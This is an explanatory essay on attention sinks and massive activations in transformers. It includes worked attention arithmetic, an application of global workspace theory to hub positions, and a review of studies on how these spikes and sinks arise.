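# Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens: broadcast hubs or no-ops?

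## How transformers move information between positions, and what a global workspace is

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text or the pieces of an image. Attention lets each part of the sequence take in information from other parts. For each part, it computes a set of weights over the parts it may draw on. People who inspect these networks often read a large weight as a sign of importance. If one word gets most of the weight while the network processes another, it presumably matters to that other word.

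That reading fits badly with the measurements. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured how much of its attention the last token gave to the first in 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Outside the two bottom layers the share was very high, often more than half. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the same pattern across language models, including small ones, even where the first token had no particular meaning for the text. In many models the first token is only a marker, the same beginning-of-sequence token placed before every text. Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that when a model is trained with this marker always first, removing it at run time makes the concentration of attention disappear.

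An attention sink is a position that draws a disproportionate share of attention. Such positions often carry a few extremely large values, known as massive activations. Researchers disagree about what sinks do. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) cites some studies that treat the sink as a way for attention to do almost nothing, and a more recent one that argues it encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. On the second view, a sink somewhat resembles a notice board for the whole network, which is roughly what psychologists and neuroscientists mean by a global workspace. Judging how close the resemblance is requires some arithmetic and a fairly exact definition of what a workspace has to do.

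### Positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, each of which occupies one position in the input sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream.

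*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a memory shared by the layers. At the first layer, the stream at each position encodes little more than the token there. By the last layer, it has changed enough for one fixed matrix to convert it into scores for every possible next token.

Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Within one pass through the network, a position can therefore affect the rest of the sequence only through other positions attending to it.

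### One attention head, worked through

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector at every position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of position *i* meets the key of position *j* to produce a score, the scores become weights, and the weights mix the values:

score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

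weight: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output: oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The middle line is the softmax function, which ensures that every weight is positive and that the weights sum to one. The value vector vⱼ is what position *j* contributes to the head's output when other positions attend to it.

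This example has three positions and follows the third, whose query is (2, 0, 0, 2). The query has four entries, so *d* is 4 and each dot product is divided by √*d*, which is 2. The keys and values below are invented.

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.844 | (0.1, 0) | (0.084, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.114 | (2, 1) | (0.228, 0.114) |
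| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.042 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.126) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, about (0.31, 0.24). Position 1 receives 84 per cent of the attention but contributes the least of the three positions, because its value vector is close to zero.

Now change one thing and give position 1 the value vector (2, 2). The weights stay exactly as they were, since they depend only on queries and keys. The output jumps to about (1.92, 1.93), and nearly all of it comes from position 1. An attention map, which displays the weights and nothing else, would look the same in both cases. This is why a large weight is poor evidence of importance: what counts is the weight multiplied by the value vector. (Strictly there is one more step. The model joins the outputs of all the heads and multiplies them by a further learned matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, and that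 matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others.)

The two versions of the example introduce the rival accounts of sinks. With the near-zero value vector, a head that puts almost all its weight on position 1 adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so its update is a no-op. With (2, 2), the update is substantial. Position 1 then supplies a constant broadcast if the update is about the same for every input, or a broadcast with content if the update changes with the input and gives the receiving positions information about it.

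Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head cannot give little attention to everything. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so three scores of −5 produce weights of one third each, just as three scores of +5 do. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first tokens as the natural place for the attention a head must assign even when no key suits the query, since every later token can attend to them. It also cites evidence that their value vectors stay small, which limits how much this attention affects the output.

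Removing a position can still change the output a lot, even if that position contributed almost nothing to it. If position 1 is deleted from the example, the softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining two positions, whose weights rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The output becomes about (1.46, 1.54), five times as long as before. Xiao and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why language models deteriorate so badly when the initial tokens are removed, because doing so removes a large part of the softmax denominator. Damage from removing a position therefore doesn't by itself prove that the position was sending information to others.

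### Which positions can attend to which

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which would teach them little if a position could attend to that token. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score to minus infinity wherever *j* comes after *i*. The weight is then zero, so each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In the example, position 3 can attend to all three positions, position 2 to the first two, and position 1 only to itself, with a weight of exactly one.

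The mask therefore lets early positions take in content from only a few positions, while many can attend to them, and the reverse holds for late positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, position 10 can take in content from 10 positions (itself included), and 991 can attend to it. Position 990 can take in content from 990 positions, and 11 can attend to it.

Vision transformers usually have no such mask. They cut an image into square patches and give each patch a position, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 has 196 patch positions. Because the model doesn't predict the patches in order, every patch can attend to every other. Many of these models also add a [CLS] token (short for "classification"), which has its own position and is designed to summarize the image rather than represent a patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information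 through attention. After the last layer, a classifier uses its vector to decide what the image shows. Some models also add register tokens, which aren't required to summarize the image and which the model may use for its own computation.

The two arrangements often occur in one system. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) studies vision-language models in which a vision encoder processes the patches, a connector turns the results into tokens, and a language decoder with causal attention processes those tokens together with the text of the question. Claims about a "sink" in such a system need to specify which component they concern, because the options for gathering and sending information differ between the encoder and the decoder.

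### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness in the brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains it with his image of a theatre. The audience, sitting in the dark, is made up of specialised processes, such as those for vision, memory, language and movement, which all work in parallel and are not conscious. Information competes for a place on one small lit stage, and whatever wins becomes available to the entire audience.

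Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide the workspace's work into uptake, processing and broadcast. Uptake selects which information enters, because the specialised processes together generate far more than the workspace can hold. Their main example is binocular rivalry, in which a viewer shown a different picture in each eye experiences the two alternately, never both at once. Processing integrates what has entered, and broadcast sends the result back to the specialised processes for further use.

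Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned the theory into a hypothesis about neurons. In one statement of it, they list five kinds of process that connect to the workspace: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. Their version adds ignition, in which one representation suddenly comes to dominate a network of workspace neurons and suppresses its competitors. This makes entry to the workspace closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. Softmax attention, by contrast, is graded and gives every permitted position some weight.

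Global workspace theory does not require the workspace to be a single place, such as one position in a transformer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite later work in which Baars and colleagues deny that any single anatomical hub could be the workspace and describe a functional hub spread over many networks. Gurnee and colleagues likewise propose that the workspace in language models is a set of representations that can appear in the residual stream at any position. A transformer might therefore have a workspace without having a hub position, so searching for hub positions is a narrower inquiry than searching for a workspace.

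In a standard transformer, each position exchanges information directly with each of the others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this kind of pairwise exchange with a workspace, a shared space in which processes pool their information. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), reports the common observation that standard language models do not seem to have a global workspace. But the same attention formula can build one. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues treated each position of a transformer as a specialist and replaced the pairwise exchange with a few memory slots. Each layer applies the attention formula twice. First the slots supply the queries and the positions supply the keys and values, so the positions compete to write to the slots. Then the roles reverse,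 and every position reads from the slots. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of positions, whereas in pairwise attention it grows with the square of that number.

Goyal and colleagues deliberately built slots into their model. Training might produce something similar without that design, at a position that first attends to many others and that many others then attend to. A hub is a position that gathers content from many positions and makes it available to many others.

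We can set aside the dispute over which kind of consciousness global workspace theory explains. A state is conscious in the access sense if it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, and in the phenomenal sense if there is something it is like to be in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the theory to cover both. Chandaria and colleagues report that some researchers think it explains only access and leaves open why broadcast should come with experience at all. Even those who use the theory to assess machines tend to be modest about it; *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) offers its indicators as a way to inform degrees of belief. Whether a position in a transformer collects and distributes content is a question only about access, and neither answer would help settle the question of experience.

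### Four tests for a hub

Several groups have proposed conditions a system must meet to have a global workspace. The most influential list, from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023), has four: specialised systems that can run in parallel; a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck and selective attention; availability of the workspace's contents to all the systems; and attention that depends on the current state, so that the workspace can be used to query the systems in succession. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce this list and give their own, which also begins with parallel modules. In their list, information must then compete for entry to the workspace, with both the modules and the workspace influencing the competition. What gets in is maintained and manipulated, and finally broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules.

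Both lists concern whole systems. Applied to a single position, they suggest four tests:

1. Many positions can write to it.
2. Entry is selective.
3. Many positions can read it.
4. Its content varies with the input, and its readers use that content.

The tests adapt the global workspace idea to transformers by treating positions as the specialised processes, as Goyal and colleagues do, although every position in a layer uses the same weights and so specialises only through what it holds. The tests also omit maintenance and manipulation, because every position would pass a test for them. The residual stream at each position persists from layer to layer, and the feedforward part of each layer transforms it.

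The third test requires many readers, whereas Butlin, Long and colleagues require the workspace's contents to be available to every module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the weaker requirement by imagining a conscious system that gains one extra module, which can send to the workspace but not receive from it. It seems odd to suppose that this addition would end the system's consciousness. In a language model with a causal mask, the first position is the only one that all the others can read, and it can take in only itself, so requiring universal access would settle the question before any experiment was run.

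Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that the workspace must be small. They suggest that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more, rather than unconscious. Chalmers similarly suggests that a high-capacity AI system might manage without a bottleneck. The second test is therefore for selection, regardless of size. A position passes if it weights some content far above the rest and shifts those weights as the input changes. A position that takes an equal average of everything it can attend to fails, however short its vector. Attention has counterparts to the two influences on entry, since the keys come from the positions that offer content and the query comes from the candidate hub's current state.

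The fourth test is the hardest to apply, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows why most clearly. He and Wu argue that the theory's central claim is about use. They trained small language models whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the first input but replace the first module's message with its message from the second input. If the receiving module ignores the message, the answer is still the room. If it merely relays an answer worked out elsewhere, the answer is the kitchen. If it combines the message (Bill) with its own memory of where people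 are, the answer is the hospital.

In their four main models, the transplant produced the combined answer in 97 per cent of cases, against 0.4 per cent without it. Among the other models, one barely used its broadcast, and of two that differed only in their training data, one relayed and the other combined. Neither measuring accuracy nor cutting the channel distinguished those two. Showing that a model has a channel, or even depends on it, therefore doesn't establish what the channel's readers do with its contents.

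A candidate hub fails the test if the components that read from it ignore its content. It passes weakly if it only relays information, and more strongly if it combines information, as the theory describes. The test is also easier to run on He and Wu's main models than on an ordinary transformer, because modules in those models can communicate only through the workspace. As He and Wu point out, intervening on one candidate in a large pretrained model leaves other pathways open.

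### Workspace unity

The tests apply to one position at a time, so several positions in a transformer could pass them. Workspace unity means having one global workspace rather than several that only partly share content. Global workspace theory assumes unity in humans, with many modules around a single workspace. Its explanation of binocular rivalry depends on this assumption, because a brain with two separate workspaces could hold one picture in each.

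The number of hubs does not determine whether a network has this property. Suppose a long text produces one hub near its beginning and another in the middle, and the first takes in a character's name. If positions that read from the second hub can also get the name there, and everything else either hub takes in is likewise available from both, the two hubs act as one workspace with two access points. If the name reaches only positions that read from the first hub, there are two workspaces with some overlap. A similar issue arises in Goyal and colleagues' design. For tasks where a model generates its output step by step, they allow a separate version of the workspace for each position, restricted to what came before it. The versions for positions 500 and 501 draw on almost the same material, while those for positions 5 and 500 have very little in common.

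## What attention sinks and massive activations are, and how they arise

Counting attention sinks requires deciding how much attention is disproportionate. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu et al.) proposed a measure for individual attention heads that many later studies have adopted.

### Measuring a sink

Take a text of *T* tokens, and let wᵢₖ be the weight that position *i* gives to position *k* in some head. The average attention that *k* receives, from itself and from every later position, is

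αₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ / (T − k + 1), with *i* running from *k* to *T*

A head has a sink at position *k* if αₖ, the average share of its attention that the position receives, is greater than 0.3. The sink ratio of a model is the share of its heads, across all layers, that have a sink at a given position, usually the first. A ratio of 92 per cent for the first position means that in 92 per cent of heads, the first token receives more than 30 per cent of the attention on average.

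If a head spread its attention evenly over the tokens the causal mask permits, the first token would get all of its own attention, half of the second position's, a third of the third position's, and so on. That averages about 0.07 over the 64 tokens that Gu and colleagues use, so the threshold of 0.3 is roughly four times what even attention would produce. They concede that they have no principled reason for using exactly 0.3, and chose it because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length. The ratio still tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons between models are fair only at a fixed length.

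Other measures compare the attention a position receives with the average across positions. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) adds up the attention each position receives and calls the position a sink if its total exceeds the mean total by some large factor, such as 1,000. The weights from each position sum to one, so in a single attention map the mean total is one and no total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, no position can qualify as a sink in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. A first token that only just meets Gu and colleagues' threshold in a 64-token text has about 19 times the mean total. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) requires only that the attention a position receives exceed the average for the other positions by a set margin. Sink counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies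 use the same measure.

The survey's definition also requires a sink to contribute little relative to the attention it gets. That would settle by definition whether sinks can broadcast anything. A better definition would refer only to the amount of attention and leave the contribution as an open question.

### Where sinks occur

In ordinary language models, most attention heads have a sink on the first token. Gu and colleagues measured the proportion of such heads on natural text, random token sequences, and one token repeated 64 times.

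| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sink appears even with random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the text means. The zeros in the last column arise because Mistral and Llama models represent only the distances between positions. Gu and colleagues prove that in such models identical tokens lead to identical vectors at every position, so every position looks like the first one and the attention disperses among them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the first one distinct.

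Model size has little effect on whether attention sinks form. They appear even in a model with 14 million parameters, and when Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters from scratch, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Instruction tuning changes the sink ratio only slightly in most of the models they compared.

In some transformers, sinks form at positions other than the first. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another, and sinks then appeared among those five, not just on the first. According to the survey, the sinks in older language models without a causal mask are structural markers such as [CLS] and the segment separator [SEP]. Diffusion language models produce text by repeatedly refining a whole sequence, and in some of them the sink moves between refinement steps. *Attention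 Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines an image generator in which the first position received the most attention less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a study that looked only at that position would find almost no sinks. Vision transformers have sinks on background patches, whose vectors often become unusually long.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the measure to Mamba, an architecture that has no softmax attention and passes information along a sequence through a running state. The paper computes an implied attention matrix for each of 200 sampled channels per layer and uses the same threshold of 0.3.

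### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations and gave them a working definition in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An activation is a single entry of the vector at one position. It is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude.

Massive activations are extremely rare. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, one middle layer holds about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Each position in this model has 4,096 channels, and the massive activations always occur in the same two, 1415 and 2533. They occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, so a text with no full stop or line break has only two.

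The tokens that have massive activations differ in other models. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on the first token only. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, they also found them on various delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". In vision transformers, massive activations again appear in fixed channels, but the patches that have them vary from image to image.

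Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in Llama 2 7B. When they set the four massive values to zero at the layer where these first appear, the model's predictions collapsed, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. When they instead replaced the massive values with their averages over 100 other texts, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. So the model depends heavily on these values being large but hardly at all on how they vary from text to text. The researchers concluded that massive activations work as biases, fixed numbers that a network adds to its calculations whatever the input.

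The second intervention limits how much information about a text the massive values could carry to the rest of the network. But it leaves the thousands of other channels at the same position unchanged, and these could still carry such information.

### How a spike appears and disappears

The 2024 study described where massive activations occur but not how the network produces them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this process step by step in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They call a position with massive activations a spike token. They also count each layer's attention and feedforward parts as separate blocks, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks.

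In that model the spike comes from block 4, the feedforward part of the second layer. Before this block, the vector at the first position has an ordinary size. Block 4 adds extreme values to the spike channels of the residual stream. Later blocks can only add to the stream, so these values stay until a block adds their opposite. Blocks 5 to 61 typically add values to these channels that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Block 62, the feedforward part of the second-to-last layer, adds values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, which returns the channels to normal.

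The spike follows a similar course in other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 56 blocks, it builds up in blocks 8 and 10 and disappears in blocks 54 and 55. In Qwen3 8B, it doesn't appear until block 14 of 72.

### The quadratic amplifier

A single feedforward block can turn an ordinary vector into one with entries in the thousands. In a Llama model, this block contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes the dot product of the normalised vector **x** at a position with two sets of learned weights, which gives a gate value and a second value. It passes the gate value through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, then multiplies the result by the second value. When the gate value is large and positive, both factors grow with **x**, so doubling **x** roughly quadruples their product.

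Each output channel adds up many such products. For most channels nothing dramatic happens. For the spike channels, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the combined weights respond to one direction in the input far more strongly than to any other. If **s** is a vector of length one in that direction and λ is the strength of the response, the output is approximately

output ≈ λ (**s** · **x**)²

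The normalisation step before the block gives **x** a length of √d, where *d* is the number of channels. The dot product of **s** and **x** is therefore √d × cos θ, with θ the angle between them, and squaring it gives

output ≈ λ × d × cos² θ

The last line of the derivation as printed in the paper is λ × √d × cos θ, which seems to be missing a square. With 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has a cos² θ of about 1/4,096 on average, so with the square included its output is about λ, while a vector pointing exactly along **s** gives 4,096 λ. Without the square, the gap would be a factor of only about 64.

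The spike channels all share nearly the same direction **s**, so a vector aligned with **s** activates them all together. The ratio between any two of these activations depends only on the channels' λ values. Massive activations therefore keep almost the same proportions from one spike token to the next, which matters for sinks.

### Why almost any first token spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position and checked whether it developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did. Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.4 to 99.9 per cent. Most of the exceptions were characters from scripts rare in the training data, and their embeddings had barely changed from their random initial values. At later positions, the tokens that had developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so.

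The first position attends only to itself, so queries and keys don't affect its attention output. Its attention block multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this matrix turns the vector towards the trigger direction **s**, and the feedforward block then amplifies it. At later positions, the attention output is a mixture that depends on the text and seldom lines up with **s**.

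Full stops and line breaks reach this state differently. In the early layers their normalised vectors are unusually large, because their starting vectors nearly match the learned scaling factors used in normalisation. Many heads at these positions then attend mostly to the position itself, regardless of the preceding tokens. This makes the delimiters similar to a first token, which can attend only to itself.

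This explanation is incomplete, because a fixed matrix doesn't necessarily send thousands of different words in one direction, and most wouldn't. Training must have produced one that does, and this seems to depend on what comes first in the training sequences. Barbero and colleagues found that if the same marker always came first in training, the sink vanished when the marker was removed, even though another token was then first.

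### From spike to sink

A spike in the residual stream doesn't reach the attention heads at full size, because each block reads a normalised copy of the stream. Current language models usually use RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector. RMSNorm also applies learned scaling factors, which the example below leaves out.

Suppose a spike token has 4,096 channels, with one at 1,000, one at 500 and the other 4,094 at a size of 1. The squares add up to 1,254,094, their mean is about 306, and the root of that is about 17.5. Dividing by 17.5 gives:

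| Channel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First spike channel | 1,000 | 57 |
| Second spike channel | 500 | 29 |
| Each of the others | 1 | 0.06 |

Normalisation leaves an ordinary token unchanged if its entries all have size 1, because their root mean square is 1. The spike token's other channels, which could distinguish one word from another, come out 17.5 times weaker than those of the ordinary token. Two spike tokens with the same two spikes and unrelated values everywhere else have a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. It would still be 0.993 if all 4,094 other entries had opposite signs in the two tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens varied before block 4 and were nearly identical after it.

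The residual stream still holds the other channels at their original size, and a head whose weights ignored the two spike channels could in principle read them faintly. When a late block cancels the spike, the other channels regain their normal strength.

For most heads, however, the vector at a spike position is nearly constant, and so is anything they compute from it. Whatever the token or text, the key is roughly 57 times one row of the head's key matrix plus 29 times another, and the value is the same combination of rows from the value matrix. Because this key barely changes, it is easy for queries to match. In some heads, the learned queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and these heads have a sink. In others, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention follows the content of the text.

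Sink tokens get high attention scores because of the direction of their keys, not their length. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than average but still gets the highest scores, because the angle between it and the queries is so small. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that many raw scores were negative for ordinary keys and slightly positive for the keys of spike tokens.

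Softmax can turn a modest gap between scores into a large share of attention for the highest-scoring token. If the first token scores 1 and each of 63 others scores −5, the first receives 86 per cent of the attention. With the same scores in a text of 4,096 tokens, it would receive only 9 per cent, which helps explain why the sink ratio falls with length. Xiao and colleagues found that the first token often receives more than half of the attention at that length. If the other scores were all equal, this would require a gap of at least 8.3.

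### Separating spikes from sinks

In the trained networks described so far, spikes and sinks occur together. To test whether one can occur without the other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models from scratch, each with about 7 billion parameters in the standard set-up, and changed one design choice at a time. The baseline follows the Llama recipe and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Their version of the sink ratio counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average, so it also includes sinks on early delimiters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

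| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate on each channel, set by the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training loss on positions before 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

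Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation step after each block, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. In the QKNorm variant, the step before attention applies only to queries and keys. Together these changes cut the largest activation to a fortieth of its size but barely changed the sink ratio. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can no longer make the others small, and the mechanism in the worked example can't operate. The sink ratio still went up, and the first token still served as the sink, so a transformer can evidently produce a sink without a spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say the model does this through alternative strategies, which they don't specify.

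The reverse also holds. In the last row, the training loss ignored early positions, so the model learned to predict only tokens with a long text before them. Massive activations grew tenfold, while the sink ratio fell by more than two thirds. The growth in massive activations is hard to dispute. The drop in sinks is less certain because, according to the appendix, every sink measurement used texts of 64 tokens, and this model was never trained to predict anything that early in a text.

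Shortening each head's queries and keys from 128 entries to 8 nearly eliminates sinks, which fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. It also makes the model worse, so the missing sinks might just reflect poor training. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced 32 heads of dimension 128 with 512 heads of dimension 8, which keeps the total size of the attention layer the same. The sink ratio was still only 11.0 per cent, although perplexity was again somewhat higher, at 10.7.

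Spikes and sinks also form without the quadratic amplifier. With a single linear layer in place of each feedforward block, the largest activation was 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9 per cent. With attention alone, the figures were 637 and 73.9 per cent. Spikes in these models build up gradually over several layers, while the amplifier makes the jump sudden and much larger.

Doubling the number of training tokens raised the sink ratio from the baseline's 46.0 per cent to 63.3 per cent but halved the largest activation. Longer training is probably also part of the reason Gu and colleagues found a higher ratio, 92 per cent, in Llama 2 7B, which trained on far more text.

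Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks serve different functions. They describe massive activations as implicit parameters, because the network has no built-in slot for a constant vector at this point and training creates one in the residual stream, where every later layer can use it. They think sinks act within single heads and favour short-range connections. A head that attends mainly to nearby words can place the rest of its attention on the first token and so ignore distant text. The gating result supports this, since a gate that can turn down a head's output makes the sink largely unnecessary, although a gate that doesn't depend on the input leaves the sink ratio above 40 per cent.

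Implicit parameters are constants, so if a spike token broadcasts anything through its spikes, the natural candidate is a constant. This applies only to the spikes. Some models have sinks but hardly any spikes, which shows that a sink's vector doesn't have to pass through this bottleneck. In those models, the sink's other channels could be read at full strength.

### Disputes over the trigger

Several other studies from 2026 give different answers to the question of what sets the process off.

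In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to a single layer in each model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3 4B. The normalisation step before that layer's feedforward block has unusually large scaling factors on channels where the first token's values are already large. The feedforward weights then amplify that token much further. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a similar account, but without a role for normalisation in producing the massive activations, and they found that two blocks contributed in Qwen2.5 7B.

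The main disagreement is about what causes sinks. Shi and colleagues hold that sinks result from massive activations and are not a by-product of softmax, pointing out that the sink appears in the layer right after the spike. In their own attention maps, however, a sink is already visible in the layer where the spike arises. Attention in that layer runs before the feedforward block, so the sink precedes the spike. They attribute this early sink to a representation that had already become rigid. The DynamicTanh and QKNorm results are a more serious problem for their view, at least as a general claim. Another is that Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights don't have to sum to one.

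Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, look for an earlier cause in how attention averages. A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. For example, the average of ten independent values with equal weights has a tenth of the variance of a single value. The first position can attend only to itself, so it has nothing to average, and its output varies much more across texts than the output at any later position. Li and colleagues argue that this difference in variance activates a few feedforward units with exceptionally large weights, which they call super neurons.

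They tested this by trying to create a sink at another position. In Llama 2 7B, they masked the eleventh token so that it could attend only to itself, and it became a new sink. In a separate test, they left the mask unchanged and multiplied the deviation of that position's head outputs from their average by a growing factor. This also produced a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. The first experiment is the most direct evidence available that a token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself, not because it comes first. This explanation also accounts for the repeated tokens in Gu and colleagues' test, since averaging identical values changes nothing and every position ends up like the first.

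Variance itself is a less convincing cause, because it is a property of many texts taken together and a network processing one text has no access to it. A beginning-of-sequence marker is the same in every text, so its first-layer output doesn't vary at all, yet models with such a marker still have sinks on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this output doesn't vary and used random tokens to avoid the problem. It seems safer to say that a vector that hasn't been averaged with others lies in an unusual region, and that the next block has learned during training to respond to vectors there.

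*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger further, to one channel of the input to the feedforward block. In Llama 3.2 1B this is channel 894, which in one example had a value of 8.8 at the first position and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. Massive activations appeared when the researchers fed the block random vectors with the largest entry moved to channel 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other channels. They found a corresponding channel in each of five other models.

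They also dispute the derivation of the quadratic amplifier, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Of their six models, only Llama 2 7B, the one Sun, Canziani and colleagues analysed in most detail, comes close to this. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, SiLU's output was less than a sixth as long as its input. Mao and colleagues instead prove that as the gating channel grows without limit, SiLU passes the units whose gate values are positive and suppresses the rest, and the output still increases with the square of the input. The channel's actual value, however, is about 9.

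Their last experiment suggests that the channel is only part of the trigger. Using ten sentences, they overwrote channel 894 at the first position and measured the average attention that the first token received in the next layer. This was 0.89 with the channel unaltered, and it stayed there for every value down to −2.5, a range that includes the channel's values at ordinary positions. The massive activations vanished only at −7.5 and below, where the attention dropped to about 0.46. An ordinary value in this channel was therefore not enough to stop the spike, so other channels must help to produce it. An attention of 0.46 is still substantial, though in short sentences the first token gets a fair amount even from heads that spread their attention evenly.

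In Llama 2 7B, at least, the rival accounts point to the same components. Li and colleagues identify neuron 7890 in the second layer as a super neuron that writes strongly to channel 2533. Mao and colleagues independently list unit 7890 as one of two that dominate the block's output. Channel 2533 is one of the two channels in which Sun, Chen and colleagues first found massive activations. Block 4 is the feedforward part of that second layer. The accounts differ mostly over which step in the chain should be called the cause.

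None of these studies explains why training should produce such extreme values. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) propose that the order is reversed during training, with sinks forming first and spikes developing in response. Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how a small change in each quantity would affect the error. The gradient for a position's value vector is the sum of the gradients from all the positions that attend to it, each multiplied by its attention weight. If 1,000 later positions each give the first token half of their attention and have the same gradient, the first token's value vector receives 500 times that gradient.

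During backpropagation, RMSNorm divides gradients by roughly the root mean square of the vector it normalised. The spike token in the worked example has a root mean square of 17.5, so its gradient would shrink by about that factor. Large activations would then protect the rest of the network from the gradient overload caused by the sink.

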